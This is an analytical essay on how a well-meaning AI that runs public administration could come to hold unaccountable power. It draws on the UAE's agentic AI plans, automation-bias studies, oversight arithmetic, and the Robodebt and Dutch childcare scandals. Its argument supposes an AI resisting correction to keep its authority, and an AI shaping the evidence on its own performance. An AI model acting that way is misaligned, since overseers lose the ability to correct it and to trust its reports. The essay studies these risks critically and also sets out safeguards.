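# How a well-meaning AI that runs public administration could come to hold unaccountable power

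## What it means to let an AI run public administration

Public administration is the part of government that carries out laws and policies. Its staff decide who receives a pension or a building permit, collect taxes, buy what the state needs, and prepare the plans and budgets that politicians vote on. Computers have helped with this work for decades. Several governments have begun to hand parts of it to AI agents, programs that use the same language models as chatbots but can also plan a series of steps and carry them out with little supervision. An *AI administrator* is an AI system, or a group of AI systems that share one configuration, that recommends, decides or plans across a large part of public administration. Some writers argue that such a system could gather power, escape correction and become impossible to remove, even if it meant well.

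The idea of using computers to help run a state predates language models by decades. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, who directed a research institute in Moscow, proposed a computer network for controlling the Soviet economy. From 1971 to 1973, Salvador Allende's government in Chile ran Project Cybersyn, a system to support decisions about the national economy. Neither project had machines that could read a citizen's letter or write a sensible reply. Language models can do both, which makes it possible to automate the large share of administration that consists of documents and judgement.

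### What officials do and whom they answer to

Many officials apply general rules to particular cases. This takes more judgement than it seems to. A caseworker may have to decide, for example, whether someone who looks after a sick parent counts as available for work. Other officials allocate money, for instance by choosing which of five hospitals gets a new scanner. Planners estimate how many teachers a region will need in ten years. Officials also draft rules, because statutes leave much of the detail to regulations and internal guidance.

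In a parliamentary democracy, the authority to do all this comes from voters. They elect a parliament, parliament passes laws and supports a government, ministers direct departments, and officials act in their minister's name. Political scientists treat each of these steps as a relation between a *principal*, who delegates a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out. A minister is the agent of parliament and the principal of her officials. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different.

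*Accountability*, the duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences, runs back up the chain. A claimant who loses her benefit can appeal to a tribunal, parliament can question the minister, and voters can remove the government. The *separation of powers* divides rule-making, execution and judgment among bodies that can check one another, so some of the people who judge decisions are outside the chain of command. Officials also provide an informal check, because among a thousand of them some will object to a bad instruction, delay it or tell a journalist.

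An AI administrator is one more agent near the bottom of this chain. It can produce explanations on demand, but it has no salary or career to lose, so the consequences have to fall on a person or institution that answers for it. When one configuration replaces a thousand officers, a mistaken instruction reaches every case at once. Replacing officers in this way is a form of *concentration of power*, in which one system or a few people make decisions that many independent people or bodies used to make.

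### Five degrees of delegation

How much authority a government gives away depends on what the system may do before a person acts. Housing support can illustrate five degrees.

| Degree | What the system does | What officials still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes text | Edit, decide and sign | A letter that tells a tenant why her benefit has changed |
| Recommending | Proposes a decision or ranks the options | Choose, and may ignore the proposal | A list of claims to investigate, the most suspicious first |
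| Deciding subject to review | Reaches a decision in each case | Check every decision before it takes effect | An award that a caseworker confirms |
| Deciding by default with exceptions | Decides and acts | Handle only the cases that the system or a claimant flags | A renewal that goes out within a minute, while unusual claims go to a caseworker |
| Planning across agencies | Sets targets and divides money and staff among public bodies | Set the goals and approve the plan as a whole | A plan that moves money from rent support to house building and rewrites the rules for both |

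When a system drafts, recommends or decides subject to review, its output does not affect the tenant until an official acts. Once it decides by default, its decisions take effect unless someone intervenes, so cases that would once have been delayed because officials were overworked are now decided without them.

Planning across agencies comes last because it affects every later case. A plan may formally be only a proposal to the cabinet, but it sets the budget and targets within which those cases are decided. The table describes only formal authority. An official who signs every recommendation without reading it keeps that authority, but the AI is in effect making the decisions.

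### The argument about a well-meaning system

An AI administrator is *benevolent* if its training and instructions lead it to make choices that tend to promote the public's good as it understands it, whether or not it has feelings about the matter. Such a system may still be wrong about what is good for the public, may not defer to people who disagree with it, and may be owned and instructed by people who are not benevolent.

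Assuming that the AI means well excludes the most familiar fear, that a machine might wish people harm. If a well-meaning AI could still come to hold unaccountable power, then improving its intentions cannot fully solve the problem.

1. Governments delegate because the system is faster and cheaper than officials, and officials gradually stop examining what it proposes. Power concentrates in the system without any law that says so.
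2. Nobody can measure the public good directly, so the system works towards *proxy measures*, measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as processing time for good service. Its results drift away from what the public would choose. Because the system also produces much of the evidence on its own performance, the drift is hard to see.
3. A system that pursues a goal competently has a reason to keep the authority it needs for that goal, and to extend it. It may therefore lack *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by its legitimate overseers.
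4. Meanwhile officials lose their skills and other ways of doing the work disappear. The arrangement reaches *entrenchment*, a state in which removing or changing the holder of power has become very costly or impossible. The legal right to end it survives. What has gone is *revocability*, the practical ability to take delegated authority back.
5. A state that depends less on the work of officials and the taxes of citizens has less need of their consent, so power settles with whoever controls the system, if anyone does.
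6. The public now lives under *domination*: it is subject to a power that could interfere in people's lives at will, whether or not it does. On one view this is wrong even if the power governs well.

These claims need different kinds of support. Officials can lose their skills and proxy measures can mislead even in a ministry whose software has no goals. The claim that a system would resist correction depends on how capable AI systems behave, which researchers can test in part. The final claim, that good government without accountability is wrong, is a matter of moral philosophy, and someone could accept all the others and still reject it. The argument can also survive the failure of a single step, because a government could find an AI administrator impossible to replace even if the system never resisted correction. Governments can respond to the argument directly by dividing authority so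 that no single system holds much of it, and by keeping every delegation revocable.

### What governments were doing in late 2026

Nearly all rich democracies use some AI in administration, and much of that use is experimental. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 member countries, with the strongest uptake in internal processes and public services. Its chapter *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) also reports that difficulties in measuring impact have led to a proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale. Governments have still tried AI in many kinds of work. An earlier OECD study, summarised in CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*, analysed 200 uses across 11 government functions.

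Agentic AI would carry these uses further. In OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group of officials from several governments defined it in September 2026 as systems of several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives autonomously over extended periods. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. This arrangement fits deciding by default and makes planning across agencies technically conceivable. The officials, who wrote in their own names and not for the OECD, agreed that capabilities are developing faster than the governance arrangements they require. OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* advises on such arrangements, including data and skills, binding and non-binding rules, audits, and the involvement of citizens and civil servants.

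Supporters of agents expect more from them than from earlier software partly because agents can have a wider reach. The World Economic Forum (2026) advises governments to organise agents around processes that cut across ministries, such as eligibility assessment, fraud detection and permits. An official can make decisions only within their own ministry, but an agent that follows one of these processes from end to end may not have that limit.

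The other is judgement. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, told RBC-Ukraine in an interview (*Україна серед п'яти країн, що найактивніше експериментують з агентною державою*) that older systems automated processes with one clear answer, such as a change of address. He sees agents as useful for work that calls for judgement, and gave the example of a Ukrainian building certificate that now takes 15 minutes. Ilves was lead author of the white paper *Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the "agentic state", a government redesigned around AI agents. The paper presents the idea as a starting point for discussion and experiment, without a fixed roadmap.

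#### The programme of the United Arab Emirates

The most ambitious national programme is that of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies. Its national assembly is advisory, so ministers do not answer to voters through a parliament as they would in a parliamentary democracy. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes". The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". It adds that the government will assess ministers and directors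 general partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards, which gives them a reason to delegate before they are sure that the system is ready.

*UAE to set up new data, artificial intelligence authority* (TradeArabia, 2026) reported that Sheikh Mohammed approved a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority on 14 June. The authority will bring public data, AI and other digital government capabilities into a single national body, according to Aldane's *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority*. This concentrates power in a human institution, and would do so even if the country's AI agents only drafted letters.

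The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, and by then the wording had softened. The state news agency WAM's report, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), gives the target as a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50 percent of operations, services and procedures. An agent that supports an operation by drafting replies might count towards the 50 percent, as might one that carries out an operation itself, such as issuing licences, and neither announcement explains how to count. The Cabinet also wants to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time for operations and for developing strategies by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 percent. Time is easy to measure, but a 90 percent gain in quality means something only once somebody has chosen a proxy for quality.

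At the same meeting the Cabinet approved FedAI, a common platform where federal bodies will develop, run and share agents, with a single gateway for access. Two days later 17 national and international partners had joined it, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). The shared agents and gateway make it easier for one configuration to spread, but FedAI is not yet a single AI administrator because each body can still build its own agents. A public assistant called Mira is due in March 2027, and the Cabinet has instructed all federal bodies to connect their services to it.

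The government has also described limits. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told a conference panel on 14 October that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70 percent could tolerate some AI. He said the government was not considering AI for the other 30 percent because the risk of a mistake was too high. He called any decision by an AI agent that affects a person's livelihood a red line. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this rule applies "especially at this point", because nobody yet knows the technology's true capabilities. A limit justified this way may be relaxed as confidence in the technology grows.

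Every AI agent in the UAE's federal government must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and both people and other AI systems audit the agents continuously. If an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible, Al Olama said, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. This makes the institution answerable for the decision, which accountability requires, but the rule doesn't specify who can compel it to answer.

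#### Systems already in use

The systems in operation are narrower than the plans. The clearest case is the Emirati labour ministry, which uses AI to check identity documents, employment contracts and photographs for work permits. The ministry says this cut the review of a transaction from around ten minutes to less than one. Gulf News' *UAE labour market* reports the ministry's count of about 13 million transactions that automation and AI completed without human intervention between January and 10 December 2025, but does not separate AI from ordinary software. The ministry's use of automation and AI is deciding by default on a large scale, at least for routine steps. A work permit affects a person's livelihood, so whether the ministry crosses Al Olama's red line depends on whether a document check counts as a decision. For inspections, the ministry uses a risk model only to recommend which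 firms to visit.

Gulf News also reports that the federal government has launched its first agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. Knowing an agent's field is not enough to tell how much the government has delegated to it. A tax auditing agent, for example, might summarise a file or choose which taxpayer to audit.

The gap between what a government says about AI and what it has built is widest in Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate. An official there said that its government aims to be the first in the world to rely entirely on AI by 2027. In Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi aims to become the world's first fully AI-powered government*, he described more than 100 uses of AI in more than 40 public bodies, with platforms that already complete over 95 percent of service requests automatically. He also expected officials to concentrate more on human judgement in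 decisions, which is hard to reconcile with relying entirely on AI. The federal Ministry of Cabinet Affairs has a target of 75 percent, and it plans to prepare policies and legislation faster. Zawya reported that its minister told staff that agentic AI "does not replace people".

Other governments are at earlier stages or have made mainly symbolic moves. *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Irish ministers received a paper on AI in public service reform in November 2026. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, and Estonia is working on identities for AI agents. Ilves, who has an interest in finding progress, told RBC-Ukraine that his initiative tracks hundreds of cases in which governments have introduced agents, but he did not think any country had yet made the systemic change he has in mind.

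No AI system is known to have the authority assumed in the argument, which is to plan across a whole administration with the power to move money and staff or rewrite rules. The systems publicly known to decide by default mostly handle renewals, document checks and similar routine requests. Evidence for or against the argument therefore has to come from these and other narrower systems, from experiments on AI behaviour, and from the record of human institutions that acquired power and kept it.

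### An invented country

To put that evidence together, imagine a country of five million people with an ordinary parliamentary constitution. One benevolent AI system ranks the tenders for public contracts, drafts the annual budget and decides 10,000 benefit cases a day. Before the system took over the benefit cases, 1,000 officers each decided ten a day. Over 250 working days, the system makes 2.5 million benefit decisions, one for every two residents.

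The system makes recommendations on tenders, but ministers still sign the contracts. It also drafts the budget, which Parliament still votes on. It decides benefit cases by default and passes unusual ones to a small human team, and claimants can appeal its decisions to a tribunal. Parliament can end the arrangement by a simple majority, although the 1,000 officers have since moved to other work.

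## How recommendations become decisions that no one answers for

Suppose that in its first year the AI system in the invented country only recommended decisions on benefit cases, and an officer read each file before signing. A few years later the officers were signing almost every recommendation, and the ministry let the system's decisions take effect without their signatures. Nobody has to plan such a change, because each step can look sensible to a conscientious official.

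### From advice to approval

The system's recommendations are usually right, and this alone gives an officer a good reason to follow them. Suppose the system decides 98 percent of cases correctly and an experienced officer, working alone, decides 90 percent correctly. Suppose also that each case has only two possible outcomes and that the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The system will then be right and the officer wrong in 9.8 percent of cases, and the officer will be right and the system wrong in 1.8 percent. So when they disagree, the system is right about five times in six. An officer who overruled the system at every disagreement would make five times as many mistakes as one who always followed it.

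An official who reviews the system's recommendations is useful because she has information the system lacks, for example from a conversation with the claimant. She should overrule a recommendation when that information gives her a specific reason to. To find such a reason she has to open the file, and in nearly every file she will see that the recommendation was correct. After a few hundred of these, it is hard to keep reading carefully.

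Overruling a recommendation is also more work and more risky for the official than approving it. Green (2021), who examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, describes arrangements in which staff must justify an override in writing and have someone sign it off, while approval may take one click. If she overrules the system and turns out to be wrong, her name and reasons are on file, whereas if she approves a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, she has done what nearly all her colleagues would have done.

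If officers change only one in a hundred of the system's recommendations, a ministry that needs to save money will ask why it pays them to read the other ninety-nine. It gives each officer more cases, which leaves less time for each, so officers change even fewer recommendations. The ministry can then cite the lower rate as evidence that the system has improved. The officers' signatures have already stopped making a difference by the time the ministry drops the requirement for them and formally lets the system decide by default.

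### Control of options and information

Ministers choosing among tenders have fewer decisions to make than benefit officers and more time for each, but they consider only what the system has put in front of them. If forty firms bid to build a hospital and the minister reads a page on each of the system's top three, the system has in practice rejected the other thirty-seven. She could ask to see those bids, but nothing on the three pages would give her a reason to.

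In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed that when voters can only accept or reject a proposal, its drafter can get a result far from what the voters want, provided that rejection would leave them with something worse. Suppose most members of the invented country's parliament want to spend 100 million on rent support, and last year's figure of 60 million stays in force if they reject the budget. If they dislike overspending and underspending equally, they will accept a draft with 135 million, because it is 35 million above what they want, while the fallback is 40 million below it. They would accept anything up to 140 million.

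A parliament that can amend the budget avoids most of this, but it needs someone other than the system who can work out before the vote what the alternative would cost and do. The problem can arise even when a benevolent system isn't trying to outmanoeuvre anyone. If it estimates that spending 135 million would do the most good, it may well present that option at length and put the 100 million option in an annex.

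Officials already use language models for some of this selection. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) drew on 31 interviews across eight public administrations and found that civil servants use generative AI to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance issues, sometimes with commercial tools outside official channels. A summary determines which facts its reader sees. If the official who made it used an unofficial tool, the reader may not know that software chose those facts. The OECD has warned that civil servants who use AI to research and design policy may come to defer to it without adequate scrutiny.

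A system can also steer a decision without recommending anything because, as Green notes, people give more weight to the factors an algorithm highlights. This influence is hard to notice. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) distinguishes obvious flaws in what chatbots tell officials from subtle bias. Someone will usually question an absurd number, but few people ask about an option the system never showed them.

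People deferred to advisers they could not follow long before AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recalls an example from *Chevron*, a 1984 US Supreme Court case that involved a technical dispute about emissions. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo calls the problem the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs experts to manage complex technology, but their expertise makes its decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. An AI administrator could put ministers and senior officials, who are supposed to direct the experts, in the same position as Justice Stevens.

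### What fifty reviewers can check

Suppose the invented country's ministry responds to these worries by assigning 50 people to review the system's benefit decisions. Each works 480 minutes a day, so together they have 24,000 minutes for 10,000 cases, or 2.4 minutes per case. In that time a reviewer can read a summary and see whether anything looks odd, but can't check payslips or telephone a landlord.

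If a proper review takes 30 minutes, the team can do 800 a day, which is 8 percent of cases. Suppose the system gets 2 percent of cases wrong, or 200 a day, and the reviewers choose their cases at random. About 16 of the errors will be among the 800 cases they review. If they catch 80 percent of those, they catch about 13 of the day's 200 errors and miss the other 187. Over a year of 250 working days, they miss almost 47,000.

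Reviewers check 8 percent of cases and detect 80 percent of the errors in those cases, so they catch 6.4 percent of all errors (0.08 × 0.8). A more accurate system would make fewer errors, but the reviewers would still catch only 6.4 percent of them. Raising that percentage requires more reviewers, faster reviews, sharper reviewers or a better way of choosing cases.

| Arrangement | Proper reviews a day | Errors caught, out of 200 |
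|---|---|---|
| 50 reviewers, cases chosen at random | 800 | 13 |
| The same, but reviewers never miss an error | 800 | 16 |
| The same as the first, but a review takes 10 minutes | 2,400 | 38 |
| 50 reviewers, with half of all errors among the cases they review | 800 | 80 |
| 625 reviewers, every case | 10,000 | 160 |

Reviewing every case would take 625 people. The country employed 1,000 officers before it automated, so full review would use up more than 60 percent of the labour the system saved. A ministry is therefore unlikely to pay for it, and when someone promises that a person will check every decision, it is worth asking how many minutes that person will have for each one.

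Choosing the right cases to review helps far more than training reviewers to perfection. Ministries therefore like to have the system flag its own doubtful cases, as the invented country does. This works for errors where the system shows some uncertainty, but not when it confidently applies a rule it has misread. Those errors matter most because the system will repeat them in every similar case.

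Random review is better suited to finding faults that affect many people in the same way. Suppose the system wrongly refuses everyone who cares for a sick parent, and that this affects 100 people a day. About eight of them will turn up in a random sample of 800, and the reviewers should recognise about six of those refusals as wrong. Within a week they would have some 30 refusals with the same cause. Fifty reviewers can therefore give the ministry a fair estimate of how often the system errs and reveal a common fault, but they cannot protect most of the people it treats wrongly on a given day. Reviewers would find the fault only if they disagreed with the system's reading of the rule, and the ministry would then have to reopen past cases to help the people already refused.

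AI could also shorten the reviews. Caputo argues that AI could let courts, legislators and the public examine large administrative records at much lower cost. If a second system assembled the relevant evidence and cut each review to ten minutes, the team would catch 38 errors instead of 13, assuming the reviewers stayed as sharp. But they would be relying on one system's account of the evidence to judge another's decision.

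### How much people really defer

The arithmetic assumes that a reviewer with enough time will catch four errors in five. Whether she does depends partly on *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to act on bad advice. For example, a benefits officer might sign a refusal even though the file shows that the claimant qualifies. It can also lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The officer might not ask about a disabled child, for instance, because the summary doesn't mention one.

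Researchers have often found automation bias, but many of their experiments only loosely resemble public administration. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine had online workers judge matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Experts working on tasks from their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none. This suggests that some of the bias came from participants who had no reason to check the recommendations.

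A series of experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people making a public-sector decision trust a recommendation more when it comes from an algorithm. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, and a second study gave the same result. The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias. These comparisons can't rule out that people defer too much to both algorithms and experts. But they do count against the idea that officials trust a recommendation more because it comes from a machine.

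In the second of these studies, participants were more likely to go along with a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. The researchers called this *selective adherence*. It would make human review harmful to some claimants, because reviewers would correct the system's errors for one group and leave them for another. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that the childcare benefits affair, which had just become a national scandal, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

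Staff at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania used a tool that scored the risk to a child, and technical faults made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with other information, including what the caller had told them. The paper also reviews earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that having to answer to others for one's decisions reduces it.

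Most of this research predates language models, which can write a persuasive case for whatever they recommend. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first unaided and then with a model's advice. The advice raised their average accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the model was wrong, physicians resisted its advice 92 percent of the time if no citation supported its answer, and only 35 percent of the time if one did.

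The physicians were experts working on questions from their own field, and earlier research had found little bias in such experts. The contrast between 92 and 35 percent may overstate the effect of the citation itself, because the physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and those the model had already convinced may have been more inclined to think it did. Still, an AI administrator would normally cite the statute and the relevant evidence with each recommendation, as good administration requires. If the invented country's reviewers caught 35 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, they would catch about six a day instead of 13.

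Deferring to an AI's recommendations can be the right policy on average. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with staff of Los Angeles nonprofit organisations who help people obtain food stamps and similar benefits. Without a chatbot, the caseworkers gave correct answers 49 percent of the time. The researchers varied the accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions from 53 to 100 percent, so a caseworker who copied even the least accurate suggestions would, on average, have been right slightly more often than the caseworkers were on their own.

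Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a related trial, reports that a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 percent on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. But during a 14-week pilot in real working conditions, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time, which is the opposite of growing dependence. They were free to ignore it, whereas an officer whose employer sends her a queue of finished recommendations has to deal with them.

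The experiments show that people can catch a machine's errors when they have independent information, time and a reason to care, but that convincing support for a wrong answer can mislead even experts. A ministry controls most of these conditions. If it allots 2.4 minutes per case, it removes the time and much of the independent information, so it should expect more deference than researchers observed at the hotline. Few ministries could say how much more. The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* (2026) found that few governments systematically measure the performance, impact or compliance of the generative AI they use.

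### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that policies assign to them. He adds that these policies also do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the results. The blame shifts to frontline staff, who had little influence over the system and little time to examine its output. Workload is part of his explanation. He told the Financial Times, in connection with the algorithms behind Gmail, that human overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

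His alternative would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision in question before adopting it, and to provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. Under this rule, the invented country's ministry would have to show how many errors its 50 reviewers catch, not just announce that they would be reviewing decisions, and it would have difficulty defending a figure of 13 out of 200.

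Green's argument is strongest against oversight that involves reviewing large numbers of individual cases. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania did provide useful oversight, so some arrangements would pass his test. Approval in advance also has a weakness when a supplier updates the system every few months, since the public will have approved a version that no longer exists. Caputo proposes that when a change to a model in effect amends the rule the model applies, the change should require the same procedure as any other amendment.

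### Why nobody has to answer

If a wrong decision gets past the reviewers, someone should still have to answer for it. A widely used definition by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, such as a minister and a parliament or an agency and a court. The actor explains its conduct, the forum questions and judges it, and the actor may face consequences.

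In the invented country, while officers still sign decisions, the system wrongly refuses a woman's claim. The officer says she followed the recommendation of a system that is right 98 percent of the time. Her manager says officers were free to reject it. The ministry says the supplier built the system, and the supplier says the ministry set the system's goals. All of these statements may be true. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Once officers stop signing, people whose claims are refused will no longer have an officer to ask.

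According to Caputo, an overseer must be able to work out both the reasons for a decision and which official or institution is responsible for it. An AI administrator might make the reasons easier to find by giving them for every decision, yet make it harder to tell who is responsible for them if that responsibility is spread across a ministry and its suppliers. The question already arises on a large scale, since US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", in an official inventory that Caputo cites.

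Two scandals of the 2010s show how accountability can fail even in a healthy democracy that uses simple software.

#### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings benefit recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but where better information was missing, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

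The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore credited her with A$1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing, so she appeared to have been overpaid benefits. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips that were several years old. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

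The software's arithmetic was correct, but officials had chosen to treat an average as proof of a debt and had removed most of the human checks that used to follow a mismatch in the data. A royal commission found in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law. But the proposal that went to cabinet said no change in the law was necessary. Human advisers had controlled which facts reached ministers, and this did more harm than the arithmetic alone.

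In 2017 members of an Australian administrative tribunal ruled that averages did not establish a debt. An appeal would have brought the question into open court, but the agency did not appeal. It accepted the result for the claimants who had won and kept using averages for others. In Bovens's terms, there was an actor, a forum and a judgement, but the judgement had consequences only for the case it decided. The government abandoned the method in November 2019, while facing a Federal Court challenge that it later conceded.

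#### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. Some had to return a full year's allowance because of a missing signature or a small contribution they had not paid, and debts of tens of thousands of euros were common.

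Software had a larger role here than in Australia. From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no information about why the model had produced a high score. The official therefore did not know why an application was under suspicion and could not explain it to the parent.

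The demands for repayment came from the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, however, not from the model. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. When parents asked for their files, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In 2017, a lawyer inside the authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all failed. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the same prime minister led the next one.

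| What went wrong | The software's part | The human choices |
|---|---|---|
| False debts in Australia | Calculated averages and generated claims on a large scale | Officials treated an average as proof, removed checks and left recipients to disprove the debt |
| Unfair suspicion in the Netherlands | Learned from data and ranked applicants, partly by nationality | Officials selected the inputs and gave reviewers no reasons for the scores |
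| Ruinous repayments in the Netherlands | None | The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, and judges agreed |
| Years of delay in both countries | Kept running as its operators had set it | Officials disregarded legal warnings, and in Australia also tribunal rulings |

People made the worst decisions in both affairs, and Robodebt did not use AI in any modern sense, so neither is evidence that AI systems seize power. But automation increased the number of cases. Australian officials had once pursued about 20,000 a year and could now start that many in a week, so a legal mistake affected a great many people before any forum had dealt with the first complaints.

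The cases are also relevant to an AI that designs policy as well as applying it. The Australian commission could establish responsibility because people had written memos, held meetings and ignored advice that investigators could later read. If an AI planner had proposed income averaging as one of several hundred measures in an annual plan, and ministers had approved the plan as a whole, an inquiry might have found no official who had chosen it. Detailed logs could make the inquiry easier than it was in Australia by recording every step, including where the idea came from. But a parliament would have to decide who ought to lose office over such a measure before it delegates the planning, because the logs would not settle that.

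### What citizens think they are losing

Citizens may notice a loss of accountability when government delegates decisions to AI, or they may be content with faster service. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with a survey experiment in the United Kingdom. They treat the government as a principal that delegates to the AI, its agent, with the public as the ultimate principal, and they identify three points of tension. *Assessability* is whether those who delegate can understand and monitor how the system decides. *Dependency* is reliance that makes the delegation hard to reverse, for instance when staff have lost the skill to do the work. *Contestability* is whether people can effectively challenge a decision.

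The terms fit Bovens's definition of accountability fairly closely. A forum cannot judge an explanation it has no way to assess, and it cannot begin to judge a decision that nobody can contest. Dependency weakens the consequences, because a government that cannot do without a system has little to threaten it or its supplier with.

The researchers analysed the answers of 1,198 people recruited to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each read three short descriptions of government work, one on tax, one on welfare and one on bail decisions. Some described the work as people do it now. Others described AI doing routine parts of it and the benefits this would bring. The rest listed the same benefits and added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that decisions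 were slipping out of control, on scales from 1 to 7.

Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust in government to 3.71, compared with 3.21 among those who read about human officials, but it also increased their sense of lost control by 0.36 points. This fits the argument about a well-meaning administrator, because a government that tracked only its trust ratings would conclude that nothing was wrong.

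The added paragraphs had much larger effects. The average score for lost control was 4.14 among people who read about human officials and 5.43 among those who read about dependency. The share who scored above the midpoint of the scale was 45.4 percent in the first group and 81.6 percent in the second. The paragraphs on assessability and contestability had almost the same effect, and all three reduced trust below its level under human officials, although participants had also read about the benefits. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent then wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call the likely course of events "failure by success," in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use until the public realizes what it has given up.

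The experiment measured perceived control, not actual control. Participants had lost nothing themselves, and most spent only a few minutes reading hypothetical descriptions and answering questions about them. Three quite different warnings had nearly identical effects, so people may have been reacting to any unfavourable paragraph about AI rather than to dependency in particular. However, in a pre-test with 301 people, the dependency text did make them more likely to believe that government could no longer function without AI. Participants' feelings depended heavily on what the researchers had told them. In the invented country, citizens who had heard only about shorter waiting times might feel fairly secure even if officers were signing without reading, while a critical newspaper article might leave citizens feeling powerless when Parliament could still switch the system off.

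## How a planner can misjudge the public good and then shape the evidence

The AI system in the invented country drafts the annual budget, including funding for the benefits service. Suppose the system aims for the best service the money can buy. That aim does not determine whether it should spend the next million on deciding claims sooner or on giving people a proper chance to dispute a refusal. Citizens disagree about such questions, and most have never had to answer one. Before the system can plan, it has to rank the possible budgets using things it can measure.

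Some parts of good service are much easier to measure than others. A computer records how long each claim takes, and reviewers can estimate accuracy by checking a sample. It is harder to tell whether a woman who lost her benefit had a real chance to change the decision. The system could survey people like her, but their answers would be another proxy, and a rough one.

### A budget of 90

Suppose the service can spend 90 million on speed, accuracy and fair hearing, and that each adds to people's welfare the square root of the amount spent on it, in millions. The first million spent on each then does more good than the tenth. Welfare is highest when the service splits the money equally, with 30 million for each, which gives 3 × √30, or about 16.4.

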